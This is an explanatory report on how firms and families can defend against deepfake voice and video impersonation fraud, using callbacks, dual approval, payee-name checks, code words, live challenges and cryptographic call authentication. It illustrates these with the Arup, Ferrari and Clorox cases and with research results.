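No participant heard a genuine prosecutor, so the experiment can't show whether warnings would make people distrust honest officials. The best version of the software misclassified about 2% of scam calls and about 2% of legitimate police calls. If it were as accurate on ordinary calls and 1 call in 1,000 were a scam, only about 5% of its warnings would be correct. That is a far higher share than for the trained staff in the earlier example, but people might still learn to ignore the warnings.

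Scammers can also prepare the target for a warning. Kim and colleagues note that a caller could answer a "fake prosecutor" alert with legal threats and forged court documents. Some calls leave no time for a warning. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), which tests software that forecasts where a call is heading, includes a fraud that builds slowly from small talk about shopping to an app and then a payment of 5 yuan. One forecast rose well before the caller mentioned money. The software missed another fraud because the caller opened with the demand, saying that a gang was holding the target's son and that the family must wire 1,000,000 yuan at once.

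## Callbacks and second approval

An employee who is warned during a call is still talking to the fraudster. Hanging up to call back ends that conversation, but it works only if the employee then calls the supposed requester and reaches the right person.

### A callback step by step

Suppose someone who sounds like the finance director asks an accounts clerk to send a supplier's payments to a new account. The firm requires a callback for any change of bank details.

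| Step | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk recognises a request that the rule covers | The rule depends on what the caller wants, not on how the caller sounds | The caller describes the change as a small correction |
| She ends the contact | She feels free to hang up on a director | The caller insists on staying on the line while she "checks" |
| She takes a number from an independent record | Nobody behind the request supplied or changed the number | She uses a number from the caller, or a fraudster has altered the record |
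| She reaches the person | The line leads to its owner | A fraudster has diverted the line |
| The person confirms the details | The person knows about the payment and is paying attention | A busy director says yes to a vague question |
| She logs the check, then pays | Someone compares the log with the payments | She fills in the log from habit, without having rung |

People calling back can easily choose the wrong number. The number on the phone's screen may be the caller's own, as it was in the Arizona State University experiment. A number in an email signature or on the disputed invoice may also have come from the impersonator.

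The firm's own records need protecting too. If a fraudster persuades someone to update a supplier's phone number in March and asks for new bank details in April, the clerk can follow the rule by calling the number on file and still reach the fraudster. The firm therefore needs to confirm any change of phone number by calling the old number.

Diverted lines are harder for the firm to prevent, because an impostor can deceive the phone company instead of the clerk. For a large payment, the clerk could call two people at the supplier on separate lines.

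The director may also not answer. If the clerk leaves a message and her phone rings ten minutes later, she has another unverified call from someone who sounds like the director, so she has to ring out again. Once she reaches him, she should ask him to name the supplier, the amount and the last digits of the account, because he may agree without listening if she reads them out herself.

Exceptions for senior people can defeat both callbacks and second approval. If the chief executive can waive a callback by phone, anyone with a good clone of the chief executive's voice can waive it too.

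### Why following the rule matters most

A simple model shows how much each part of the procedure contributes. Let c be how often staff follow the callback rule, m the chance that they pay a fraudster when they don't follow it, and f the chance that a callback fails to stop the fraud. Then

loss rate = (1 − c)·m + c·f

The first term counts losses from skipped callbacks, and the second counts losses from callbacks that fail. With invented values of c = 0.9, m = 0.3 and f = 0.02, the loss rate is 0.03 + 0.018, or 4.8% of fraud attempts. If better fakes raise m to 0.6, the loss rate becomes 0.06 + 0.018, or 7.8%. Without a callback rule, the same improvement in fakes would raise losses from 30% to 60%.

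The table keeps the better fakes and changes one value at a time.

| Situation | Loss rate |
|---|---|
| No rule | 60% |
| Staff follow the rule half the time | 31% |
| Staff follow it 90% of the time | 7.8% |
| As above, and training lowers m from 0.6 to 0.5 | 6.8% |
| As above with m at 0.6, but callbacks never fail | 6.0% |
| Staff always follow the rule, and 2% of callbacks fail | 2.0% |

Perfecting the callback lowers the 7.8% rate by 1.8 percentage points, while getting staff to make every callback lowers it by 5.8. A ten-point improvement in how well people resist fraud without the check lowers it by only one point. Failed callbacks become the larger source of losses only when staff follow the rule more than about 97% of the time.

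These rates apply to each attempt, and a fraudster can try again. A firm that faces ten independent attempts in a year has a 56% chance of losing money at least once if the rate is 7.8%, and an 18% chance if it is 2%.

The model is also too optimistic because it treats skipped callbacks as random. Staff probably skip them most often when the caller is most convincing. Suppose one attempt in five is especially persuasive, and in those attempts staff follow the rule only 60% of the time and would pay 90% of the time without a check. If c and m still average 0.9 and 0.6 across all attempts, the loss rate is about 10%.

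Better fakes could lower c as well, because a clerk who is sure she has just spoken to the director sees less reason to ring him. If c fell to 0.8, the loss rate would be 13.6%. A callback rule therefore protects against better fakes only if staff follow it even when they have no doubts.

It is uncertain how large c is in real firms, because none of the randomised trials described earlier measured how often staff ring back. The case for callbacks therefore rests mainly on how they work and on individual frauds, rather than on a measured fall in losses. Many people in the role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues broke a rule they had just heard, so a firm can't assume that 90% of its staff will follow one under pressure.

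A firm could start by taking 100 recent changes of bank details and searching its phone records for an outgoing call to the number on file. If it found calls for 90 of them, the true callback rate would probably be between about 83% and 94%. But most of those requests would be genuine and made without pressure. The firm would have to place simulated calls to learn what happens when a "director" objects to the delay.

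### Approval by two people

Many firms also require a second person to approve a payment. One employee enters it, and another, using a separate login, must release it before the bank sends the money. The firm assumes that the approver will form her own judgment, has time to do so, and can refuse without getting into trouble.

If two people each had a 30% chance of accepting a fraudulent request, and they judged it independently, both would accept it 9% of the time. But they rarely judge independently. An approver often sees only a form that a trusted colleague has filled in. If she releases 80% of the fraudulent payments that the first employee submits, 24% of fraudulent requests get paid, not much better than the 30% with no second approver. If both joined the same fake video call, a better fake would make both more likely to accept the request.

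Fraudsters can also avoid second approval by splitting a large sum into payments below the limit. The control fails too if the second approver goes on holiday and leaves her login with the clerk, who can then give both approvals.

The approver adds more protection if she checks that the callback was made instead of judging the story. Suppose the clerk rings back 90% of the time, and the approver notices 80% of the missing callbacks and insists on them. Callbacks then happen in 98% of cases. With m at 0.6 and f at 0.02, the loss rate falls from 7.8% to 3.2%. An approver who personally rings the director also protects the firm against a dishonest clerk, because the clerk can't invent the confirmation.

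### Checking the payee's name

Banks can compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. In the UK, this service is called Confirmation of Payee. The receiving bank looks up the account, and the payer sees whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match before deciding whether to send the money.

The check works well against a fraudster who claims to be an existing supplier with a new account. If the clerk enters the supplier's name and the account belongs to someone else, she sees a mismatch. She may still pay if the caller has already explained it away, perhaps by saying that the supplier is changing its name. Legitimate payments can also produce mismatches, such as when a business trades under one name and banks under another, and staff who see many of them may start to ignore them.

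A fraudster can avoid a mismatch by giving the account holder's real name and a reason to pay that person. If the fake director says the money is for an adviser on a secret acquisition, the name given for the adviser will match the account, and the payment will pass the check even though the firm owes that person nothing.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator reports that more than 320 organisations offer the check and that it has extended the check to over 99% of firms using Faster Payments, the country's system for near-instant transfers. The regulator says the check has helped prevent fraud and misdirected payments, but these figures don't measure how much.

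A recent independent evaluation doesn't settle the question either. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that losses to authorised push payment scams, in which victims send the money themselves, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after October 2024. This implies a fall from roughly £350 million to £275 million. The evaluation examined two measures other than name checks, a new requirement for payment firms to reimburse victims and the publication of data on firms' fraud performance. The UK also finished extending name checks in October 2024, so a simple comparison of losses before and after that month can't separate the effect of name checks from that of reimbursement.

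Payment firms in the euro area have had to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since October 2025. Businesses that submit payments in batches can opt out, which saves time but removes the check from payments that staff might not review individually.

### The Arup fraud

The $25 million video-call fraud mentioned earlier happened at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police account without naming the company.

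The Arup fraud began in January 2024, when a finance employee received a phishing email from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The sender invited him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside.

A police superintendent told reporters that everyone in the meeting except the employee was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Police believe the fraudsters used public video and audio of the people they imitated and recorded the meeting in advance, so the employee never had a conversation with the "CFO". The impostor gave instructions, found an excuse to end the meeting, and sent further orders by instant message.

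The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over a week, the South China Morning Post reports. The transfers totalled about HK$200 million. Police received a report on 29 January, after the money had been sent. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used "fake voices and images", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the case "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) and said that the fraudsters had compromised none of the firm's systems. He didn't say which payment checks Arup had, and neither did the police in their public statements, so it is unclear whether the firm lacked a callback rule or the employee skipped one.

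A call to the real CFO's usual number would probably have exposed the Arup fraud. If nobody had tampered with Arup's systems, the number in the staff directory should have been correct. The employee made 15 transfers, averaging about HK$13 million ($1.7 million) each, and could have called before any of them. A callback halfway through might have saved around half the money. A weekly limit on the total sent to new accounts could also have forced someone to stop and check.

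The fraudster had sent the invitation to the video meeting, so the meeting was part of the request and not independent confirmation of it, although it may have felt like a check.

Second approval would have helped only if the approver had checked the request against information that didn't come from the fraudsters. The Standard reports that, according to police, other employees were also told to attend the meeting, and that the fraudsters contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. An approver they had already contacted might have approved the payment too. A payee-name check would also have been weak protection, because the employee expected to send money to unfamiliar accounts for a secret deal.

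Hong Kong police describe a similar case from May 2024. An employee of a multinational trading company got a WhatsApp message from a fake CFO and joined a nearly 30-minute video conference, where the impostor told them to transfer almost HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudster played altered public videos during the meeting. Here too, the first message and the apparent confirmation came from the same source.

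### The password resets alleged by Clorox

Impostors seeking access to a network often call the IT help desk, where staff can reset lost passwords. In July 2025, Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, sued the IT services company Cognizant over calls to a help desk that Cognizant ran for it. The calls preceded a cyberattack in August 2023.

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes a call that Clorox alleges took place. The caller claimed to be an employee who needed a new password for Okta, a login service. When the help-desk agent asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network, the caller claimed not to have that password either, and the agent reset both. The caller then said that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, wasn't working, and the agent reset that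 too.

In further calls that day, the intruder allegedly obtained more resets and changed the phone number that received the employee's text-message codes. The intruder then used the same approach to take over the account of someone in IT security. Clorox says nobody ever verified the caller's identity.

Under the procedure Clorox describes, agents had to send callers to a verification and self-reset tool called MyID. If the tool was unavailable, they had to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. After a reset, they had to email both the employee and the manager. Clorox alleges that the agent skipped all of these checks.

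Cognizant rejects the blame. It told CRN that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that Clorox's own security was inept (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*). *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed an intentional misrepresentation claim but let most of the $380 million suit continue. That decision doesn't establish that the calls happened as Clorox says.

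The published allegations don't involve a cloned voice. Clorox says the caller simply asked, without any elaborate trick. If that is right, c was zero on those calls, and training the agent to hear flaws in synthetic speech would have made no difference.

The written procedure also had weaknesses. An outsider can often find a manager's name on a professional networking site and guess a username from an email address, so an agent who asked for both could have followed the fallback rule exactly and still let an impostor in. An email to the employee might have reached an account the impostor now controlled, so the manager's copy mattered more, but even that copy would have arrived after the reset.

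Calling the employee's number on file before any reset would have been a stronger check. But the alleged change of phone number shows how an intruder could defeat later callbacks. If the help desk had called the new number to confirm the next request, it would have reached the impostor.

### Surveys and official advice

In spring 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 297 heads of cybersecurity. Over the previous 12 months, 41% had recorded at least one deception attempt involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% had recorded one on a video call (Gibson, 2026, *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise*).

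Gartner's own figures don't support the headline. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gives 43% for audio and 37% for video from a survey of 302 security leaders the year before. The differences between the two surveys are well within sampling error, so they aren't evidence that the share of organisations affected rose or fell. The number of attempts against each organisation could still have changed.

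Surveys also give uncertain evidence of how common these attacks are. A security chief can count only the attempts that staff noticed and reported, and may not know whether a suspicious voice was synthetic. Police figures, like the FBI's, probably miss many cases. The Hong Kong government says police there received three fraud cases involving deepfakes from January to November 2024.

*1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) describes a smaller survey of 85 people at US financial institutions. Of these, 25% knew of a suspected or confirmed deepfake incident at their organisation, and another 21% weren't sure. Only 8%, about seven people, were highly confident that their employees could recognise AI-generated scams. Most of the organisations had never rehearsed their response to a deepfake. Tandem, which ran the survey, sells risk and compliance software and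 so has an interest in the result.

Gartner advises employers to stop teaching staff to "spot the fake" and to make checking the normal response to any consequential request by email, voice or video. It also recommends simulations that test whether staff verify and report requests. This is sensible advice, but Gartner's survey counted incidents and didn't compare organisations that follow the advice with those that don't.

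Gartner also recommends comparing reports of impersonation with password resets, new devices and financial transactions (Poireault, 2026, *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes*). Software could look for patterns like the one Clorox alleges, in which one employee had several resets and a new phone number in a day. This might limit the damage after an agent skips the identity check.

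In the 2024 reply to the legislator, Hong Kong police suggested asking a person on video to turn their head and watching for anything abnormal. That could have exposed the Arup meeting, which was prerecorded, but a good live face swap might pass. Police also suggested testing the person with questions, which works only if the impostor doesn't know the answers.

Their advice to verify by phone doesn't depend on spotting a flaw in the image. But it is about relatives and friends who ask for money in a video or recording, while both company frauds in the same document involved a fake boss. The FBI's 2024 advice to hang up and ring the organisation directly is closer to a proper callback. The World Economic Forum (2025) also lists callbacks to pre-verified numbers and agreed code words as emerging good practices.

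### Costs and delays

A callback takes little staff time. If it takes ten minutes and staff time costs $40 an hour, each one costs about $6.70. A firm that makes 50 a week would use around 430 hours of staff time a year, at a cost of about $17,000.

Whether a callback is worthwhile depends on the size of the payment. With m at 0.6 and f at 0.02, ringing back about a fraudulent $100,000 request saves $58,000 on average, so callbacks would pay for themselves if 1 in 8,700 such requests were fraudulent. For $1,000 requests, 1 in 87 would have to be fraudulent. This ignores any cost of delay, but it suggests that a firm shouldn't ring back about every small invoice.

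A change of bank details puts several months of invoices at risk, even if each invoice is small. Once a clerk accepts a false account number, every later payment to that supplier goes to the fraudster until the supplier complains.

Delay can be a bigger problem than the extra labour. A genuine payment may have to wait because the director is on a plane, and the supplier may charge a late fee. Firms can reduce the problem by naming deputies who can confirm requests and by telling suppliers in advance that new bank details take two working days to process. Honest suppliers can then plan for the delay, and clerks can cite the rule without accusing anyone of fraud.

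The UK's wider effort against payment scams provides some evidence about delay. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) concludes that stronger controls seem to have made some payments slower or more difficult, but finds limited evidence of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses. Payment firms' costs rose, though most firms appear able to absorb them in the short term. These findings cover banks' fraud controls in general, so they are weak evidence of the burden on a company whose own staff must reach a director before every urgent transfer.

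## Shared secrets, live challenges and authenticated calls

A callback can't confirm who is calling when a director is on a plane or a daughter's phone is switched off. People can instead check a caller's identity during the call by asking for something only they and the real person know, setting a task that an AI generator can't yet perform, or using a device that proves it took part in the call.

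### Code words and personal questions

A family code word is a word that relatives agree on in advance and ask for when a call seems wrong. It tests what the caller knows, so even a perfect voice clone doesn't help an impostor answer. But it is useless if nobody asks for it, if the real relative forgets it or if the impostor learns it. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, therefore overstates the protection when it calls the code word people's "only foolproof line of defense" against cloned voices.

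People may well forget to ask for a safe word. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes Jennifer DeStefano, who received a fake ransom call in what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter's voice. She told US senators that people almost never stop a loved one in despair to check who they are.

LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94, many of whom had already agreed code words with their families. They warn that to use a code word, people must first recognise a call as suspicious, which becomes harder as fakes improve. A family can avoid this problem by agreeing that nobody sends money after a call without hearing the word.

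No published study seems to have tested whether families remember code words, or ask for them, under stress. The 14 participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw code words as the only immediate defence against AI impersonations of relatives, but the study did not test this.

The closest evidence on whether people will remember a code word comes from the security questions that websites ask when people forget their passwords. Schechter, Brush and Egelman found in *It's no secret* (2009) that people forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. Bursztein and Caron reported in *New Research* (2015) that 40% of Google's English-speaking US users couldn't recall their answers when they needed them. A code word could be easier to remember than an old answer on a form, but families rarely use it. Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes and has a code word with his wife, told Scientific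 American that couples should ask each other for their code word now and then.

Genuine relatives may give a wrong answer because they have forgotten the agreed word. Suppose 100 people get an urgent call from a relative asking for money, 10 of the callers are impostors, and 20% of the 90 genuine relatives have forgotten the word. If all 10 impostors and those 18 relatives answer wrongly, nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers come from genuine relatives. A wrong answer is therefore only a reason to ring back, though a right one is strong evidence that the caller is real.

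Code words also leak. One of the magazine's editors suggested a secret question to her family, and a relative immediately posted the answer in a group text. An impostor could call the daughter first, pose as her mother and ask to be reminded of the word. Families can prevent this by agreeing that only the caller ever says the word.

Another editor and his brother use an authenticator app that shows them both the same six-digit code, which changes regularly. One brother reads out the first three digits and the other replies with the last three. An impostor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing three digits, and an overheard code soon stops working. But each brother needs his own phone, so the method would fail in the common story of a relative calling from a borrowed phone.

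People can ask a caller personal questions without arranging anything beforehand. One woman in the focus groups asked a caller claiming to be her grandson which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up. A better-prepared fraudster could have found a name online. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that language models with web access can find and profile social media users from just a username.

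Attackers can guess some answers without researching the target. Bursztein and Caron calculated that a single guess, "pizza", would match 19.7% of English-speaking users' answers about their favourite food. In the 2009 study, acquaintances guessed 17% of the answers of people who wouldn't trust them with their email password. False answers don't necessarily help, because many people choose the same ones. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) found that false answers were a significant cause of the questions' weakness.

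Asking two questions may add less security than Google's figures suggest. In Google's analysis, an attacker with ten guesses has a 6.9% chance of getting a user's city of birth, a 14.6% chance of getting the father's middle name, and a 1% chance of getting both. The 1% comes from multiplying the other two figures, which assumes the answers are unrelated, but an impostor who finds a family tree online may get both at once. The second question also makes it harder for genuine users to pass, since only 59% would remember both answers.

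### The Ferrari attempt

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) bases its account on unnamed people familiar with the incident, and Ferrari declined to comment. The messages mentioned a big acquisition, asked the executive to prepare to sign a confidentiality agreement and urged discretion. They came from an unfamiliar number with an unfamiliar profile picture.

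A phone call followed, in a convincing copy of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said that he was using a different number because the deal was confidential, and that the deal required a currency-hedge transaction. The executive became suspicious and began to notice slightly mechanical intonation. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

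It was a good question because the answer was recent and came from a conversation between the two men. An impostor could easily have looked up a birthplace or a former employer. The real Vigna might have forgotten the title, but he could have suggested another check.

The executive asked a personal question only after the strange number, the secrecy and the sound of the voice had made him suspicious. He might not have asked it if the voice clone had been better and the number better disguised. The case shows that a personal question can stop an impostor, but one success reported in the press is not evidence of how often people think to ask.

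### Live challenges on video and audio calls

A live challenge is a task that a person can do easily but a generator may do badly. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking suspicious callers to press on their nose or turn around, and argued that this gave defenders an advantage over attackers. A live face swap can copy the impostor's movements, so the challenge has to make the fake look wrong.

Such tasks work because a generator works best in conditions similar to its training data. In *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) trained face-swap models on video of one person's head moving in a single direction. Those models performed poorly on other directions, while a model trained on all directions performed well on each.

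GOTCHA, their system for video calls, uses four types of challenge:

- **Covering the face** with a hand, sunglasses or a mask.
- **Moving the head** in several directions.
- **Changing the face's shape**, for example by pressing a finger into a cheek or sticking out the tongue.
- **Changing the light** with a flash.

The researchers filmed 47 people doing eight such tasks and made deepfakes of them with three systems. Forty-three people who had passed a test on recognising deepfake flaws then rated clips of real people and of fakes from two of the systems.

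The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random fake gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine clip. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 88.6%, and the team's software scored 80.1% in a separate test. Two existing deepfake detectors scored 50% and 54% on the challenge videos.

People were 81.2% accurate, but two-thirds of the clips they judged were fake, so always answering "fake" would have scored 67%. The tasks raised ratings of how fake a clip seemed by 25% for the more convincing deepfakes, but also by 12% for real video.

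*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) applies live challenges to phone calls. The researchers recorded 100 people doing 20 tasks and cloned their voices with FreeVC, an open-source voice conversion system. Detection software had an AUC of 56.0% on ordinary speech and 88.7% on the ten most revealing tasks, which included whispering, speaking through a cupped hand, using a high pitch and talking over music.

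The team then tested people on a harder selection of convincing clones and an equal number of real clips. The middle column below is calculated from the published results for each task.

| Who decided | Ordinary speech | Average of ten challenges | Overall, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 52.2% | 74.6% | 72.6% |
| People shown the software's verdict | 66.7% | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| Software overruled people when more confident | 88.4% | 83.7% | 84.5% |

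Challenges clearly helped people working alone, who were close to guessing on ordinary speech. Their accuracy depended on the task: they were right 85% of the time when the caller cupped a hand over the mouth, but only 59% when the caller spoke foreign words.

The case for combining people with software is weaker, because the software alone was right 87.7% of the time and adding people made it less accurate. When the software was wrong and a listener had been right, the software's verdict changed the listener's mind in 30% of cases. Mittal and colleagues still prefer to keep people in control, partly because a genuine call can't be recovered once it has been cut off. The combined method also did better on ordinary speech than on the average challenge, so these figures don't show that a call centre already using the software would gain from setting callers challenges.

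Genuine callers can fail challenges too. Listeners who checked the original recordings judged that about one in seven didn't carry out the task properly.

### Why challenges expire

Once developers know which tasks expose a generator, they can train it on examples of those tasks or add software to handle them. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) tested nine tasks in an earlier system for audio calls. A year later, the PITCH team found six of the nine ineffective against the newer FreeVC. The two teams scored the tasks differently, so better voice conversion may not explain every failure.

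GOTCHA also tested a stronger face-swap model, trained for about three weeks on more varied footage of its target and given an extra component to separate the face from objects in front of it. The model withstood many of the tasks, especially those that covered the face. Four tasks in a row still exposed it, but a longer sequence also gives a genuine caller more chances to look odd. This attack needs plenty of footage, so a finance director who often speaks at conferences is more vulnerable than most private individuals.

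*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent retest. It covered 108 live sessions with six people and two public face-swap programs. Only software judged the sessions. The software's AUC was 87.8% while people held still for two seconds and 98.8% across the tasks that followed.

Some of that gain may come from having more video. Each session included at least five tasks, and the researchers didn't compare the sessions with an equally long period of holding still. For single tasks, the gains from turning the head were smaller and not statistically significant.

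Covering the face was the most revealing type of challenge in GOTCHA, but it made detection worse against FaceFusion, one of the 2026 programs, with an AUC of 84.0% compared with 91.0% for holding still. Firc and colleagues had switched on a FaceFusion feature that keeps hands in front of the swapped face. They didn't test the program with the feature off, so they can't be sure it caused the difference.

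The complete system missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. The fakes also took about a second longer to complete each task. A person on a video call would struggle to rely on this delay, because a slow connection or a confused caller could cause it too.

Even if no generator could ever pass a live challenge, passing it would show only that the caller wasn't using one. An impostor who speaks in his own voice, as the Clorox caller may have done, can pass by whispering or clapping when asked.

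### What a device can prove

Cryptographic signatures don't depend on how a caller looks or sounds. When a customer registers a phone with her bank, the phone creates two linked keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the bank. In an example with tiny numbers, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33.

1. The bank sends the phone a random number, 5.
2. The phone raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 14. This is the signature.
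3. The bank raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, the number it sent, so the signature is valid.

A fraudster who records the 14 can't use it again, because if the bank sends 6 next time, the right answer is 30. Real keys for this method are hundreds of digits long, so that an impostor can't work out the private key from the public one.

A valid signature shows that the registered private key was used, but not who was holding the phone, whether that person was honest or whether a fraudster was telling them what to approve.

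**Signed caller ID** applies the method to phone numbers. Under STIR/SHAKEN, a system used in the United States and Canada, the caller's phone company signs a statement about the caller's number, and the recipient's company checks it. The highest rating means the caller's company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.

This makes it harder to fake a relative's number, but the signature can disappear when a call passes through older telephone equipment. A fraudster can also rent a number in the ordinary way and get the highest rating, because the signature covers only the number, not the name or voice of the person using it.

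**In-app confirmation** helps when the caller claims to be from a bank. Some banks, including Monzo in the UK, show in their app whether they are on the phone to the customer. The customer opens the app herself, so she gets much of the benefit of a callback without hanging up. The app only covers calls from that bank, so it can't check someone who claims to be a police officer, and it helps only if she thinks to look.

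**Passkeys and security keys** replace passwords with signatures. A security key is a small physical device, while a passkey usually sits on a phone or computer. The signature covers the website's address, so one made on a fake site won't work on the real one. Employees also have no password to read out to a caller.

Google began requiring its staff to use security keys in early 2017. The next year it reported that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost control of a work account to phishing. That is far more encouraging than the small gains in trials of phishing training, though Google had no comparison group and could count only the takeovers it discovered. A security key protects the login but not any payment made afterwards, so the Arup employee could have used one and still sent the money.

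Researchers are trying to bring similar proof to ordinary voice calls. *CallShield* (2026) hides the answer to a cryptographic challenge in the sound of the call. It processes the sound in 40-millisecond pieces to avoid a noticeable delay, and needs no internet connection. The two sides must already share a key, so it can identify a known colleague but not a stranger.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (Li, 2026) describes a system in which the caller's phone emits ultrasound and picks up its reflections from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. The phone uses the reflections to mark the outgoing speech, and the other person's phone checks the mark. This is meant to tie the voice to a real person speaking into that phone. Li points out that detecting a live speaker isn't enough to establish identity, because an impostor can talk into a phone while feeding cloned speech into the call.

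### Effort, coverage and lost devices

| | Does a better fake weaken it? | Effort | Who it covers | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code words and personal questions | Only if people wait for doubts before asking | A few seconds, plus occasional practice | People who already know each other | They agree a new secret |
| Live challenges | Yes | About 6 seconds for one spoken task, up to a minute for several on video | Anyone able to do the task, including strangers | Researchers must find new tasks |
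| Signed calls, bank apps and login keys | No | Little after setup | People with a registered device or a supported phone service | The owner must prove who she is in another way |

None of these checks works in every case. An investor who meets an adviser online shares no family secret with him, and the adviser can honestly register his own phone, so his calls would pass authentication. A live challenge might expose his face swap, but it wouldn't help the investor judge the investment.

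These checks can also work less well for people with disabilities. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a blind or low-vision participant worried that visual checks were inaccessible and that voice checks might be the most vulnerable to AI. Another participant's family had adopted code words without official guidance. The PITCH paper acknowledges that its system would need adjusting for people with speech impediments.

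Device-based authentication is hardest to maintain when a device is lost, because the employee needs a new key and an impostor can claim to need one too. If the help desk accepts a familiar voice or a manager's name as proof of identity, as Clorox's fallback procedure allegedly allowed, even the strongest login key won't protect the account from an impostor who passes that check. Many passkeys also sync through an Apple or Google account, so anyone who takes over that account may be able to recover them.

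If personal questions replace the device check, users can again forget the answers and impostors can again guess them. Google's users received and entered reset codes sent by text message more than 80% of the time, while 60% could recall their security answers. But the codes go to whoever controls the phone number on the account, and an intruder may have changed that number.

A firm can reduce its reliance on the help desk by giving each employee a second key to store away from the first. If an employee loses both, someone who knows her can confirm her identity in person. The firm can also wait a day before letting the new key approve payments, which gives the real employee time to notice a reset she didn't request.
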